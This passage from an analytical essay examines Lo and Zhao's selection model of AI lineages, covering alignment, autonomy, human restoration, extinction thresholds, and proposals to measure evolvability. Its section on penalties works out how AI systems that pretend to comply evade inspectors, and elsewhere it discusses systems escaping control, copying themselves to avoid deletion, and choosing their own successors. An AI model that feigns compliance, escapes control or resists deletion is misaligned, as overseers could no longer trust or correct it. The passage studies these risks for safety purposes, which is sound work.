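Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, and *c* is the fraction of growth lost to alignment. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage's autonomy, *a*, is its capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. A negative result means selection favours zero alignment, and a result above 1 means it favours full alignment.

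The table shows the results when *p* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomy | Aligned share favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

Both conditions are hard to meet. Alignment disappears if people choose correctly only 74 per cent of the time, even if the AI systems can't recover without them. It also disappears once a lineage can do a little over half as much as people can to restore it, even if people always choose correctly.

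People's judgments may well be less accurate than the model requires. Protests led to a restoration of sorts for GPT-4o, but many protesters gave emotional support or conversational style as their reason. If people restore systems they like as readily as systems that help them, targeting accuracy falls towards one half, and the advantage of being helpful disappears.

Rewarding help in ordinary times can favour alignment more than restoration does. Suppose people give a bonus worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal growth and correctly choose the aligned copy 90 per cent of the time. Aligned copies then get the bonus 90 per cent of the time and self-directed copies 10 per cent, a difference worth 10 per cent of growth. This makes up for all the growth a copy loses by being aligned, so selection favours full alignment. Customers who can tell which assistant helped them, and who pay more for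 it, give developers a stronger reason to make helpful systems than occasional restoration would.

### How the advantage can disappear

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can also undermine the conditions that made alignment advantageous. A lineage can protect itself by helping people or by putting resources into its own recovery. If resources put into recovery come to protect it more than the same resources put into helping, selection favours dropping alignment completely.

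Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers look after twice as many copies, each copy gets half as much help on average. In the table, this would raise autonomy from 0.25 to 0.5 and, with perfect targeting, reduce the aligned share from 26 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

People may also stop selecting carefully. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the results. This gives each person a reason to leave the checking to others, as each hospital did with tests of Epic's sepsis model. In the theoretical model, careful selection survives only if those who do it keep enough of the benefit and enough other people do it too.

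Even if selection favours some alignment, there may be too little of it for people to survive. Suppose AI systems come to vastly outnumber people. Without AI, the human population would grow by 1 per cent per generation. If all AI copies were aligned, they would add 4 percentage points to this, and if all were self-directed, they would subtract 5. To avoid shrinking, the population needs about 44 per cent of copies to be aligned, because 1 + 0.44 × 4 − 0.56 × 5 is about zero. With perfect targeting and autonomy of 0.25, only 26 per cent of copies in the most successful lineage are aligned, so the human population shrinks towards extinction by about 1.6 per cent per generation.

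In the model, people go extinct only if AI systems can keep growing without human help. If the systems can't recover from shocks by themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so their numbers collapse and the human population recovers. This dependence on people prevents extinction even when it doesn't make the systems aligned enough for the human population to grow steadily.

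Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one simulation 1,000 times, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of runs, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early shocks helped because they slowed the growth of AI and gave people more time to increase in number and restore more copies.

The model is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting when they will fail. Lo and Zhao say that the important quantities are hard to estimate, and they assume AI's effect on human population growth rather than estimating it. In some of their simulations, selection takes between 12 and 45 human generations to bring a population close to the favoured mixture, whereas developers can redesign an AI system in months.

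### Penalties that favour pretence

People could also penalize self-directed systems directly by denying them computing power or refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system under such a policy. Complying reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to comply by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of the compliant and openly self-directed systems, but they never catch the pretenders. The table shows growth relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

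| Growth lost by systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Self-direction is the best strategy when the penalty is weak, and real compliance is best when it is moderate. But when the penalty is very strong, pretence is best, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake and never punish pretenders. With these numbers, compliance is best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If inspectors made half as many mistakes, compliance would beat pretence however strong the penalty was.

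A system that has survived strict inspection is not necessarily more trustworthy than one that has survived moderate inspection. We also need to know how often the inspectors are wrong and how easily a system could fool them. If control ends, compliance can fade once it no longer brings an advantage. For example, if alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent and brings no advantage, the size of an aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations.

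### Reading merit from survival

As long as people control which AI systems have successors, Boudry and Friederich's position seems closer to the truth than Hendrycks's. Customers, companies and regulators mainly determine which assistant leads, and there is no general reason to think the leader is more selfish than its rivals. But its success is evidence only that it has the traits these groups reward, which may include flattery. Hendrycks's suspicion is still justified for particular traits, especially when a system survives because its owners can no longer do without it.

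If AI systems become more autonomous, survival could change from evidence that a system is helpful to evidence that it is harmful. Suppose that half of all AI systems are helpful and half are harmful. Under human control, 70 per cent of the helpful ones and 30 per cent of the harmful ones survive, so a survivor has a 70 per cent chance of being helpful. If systems then begin to copy themselves, and survival depends on avoiding deletion, perhaps 30 per cent of the helpful ones and 50 per cent of the harmful ones survive. A survivor then has a 37.5 per cent chance of being helpful. On Lo and Zhao's account, survival could also become weaker evidence gradually, as AI systems need less help from people.

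Boudry and Friederich also consider the possibility that advanced AI systems would deliberately plan their own successors. They argue that this selection would not be blind, since the systems would choose traits with foresight, much as human breeders do. But the systems would choose by their own standards. If the first systems to choose cared about people, their successors might be better for us than anything people could have selected. Otherwise, their successors could be excellent by a standard that gives people no weight.

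It would therefore help to know how far a system has moved from being bred by people towards evolving on its own terms. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until it can be measured. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to developers' existing checks for bias, deception and dangerous abilities. The assessment could record how many copies of a system are running without permission, whether its operators can still shut them all down, and how much AI systems influence the choice of the next version.
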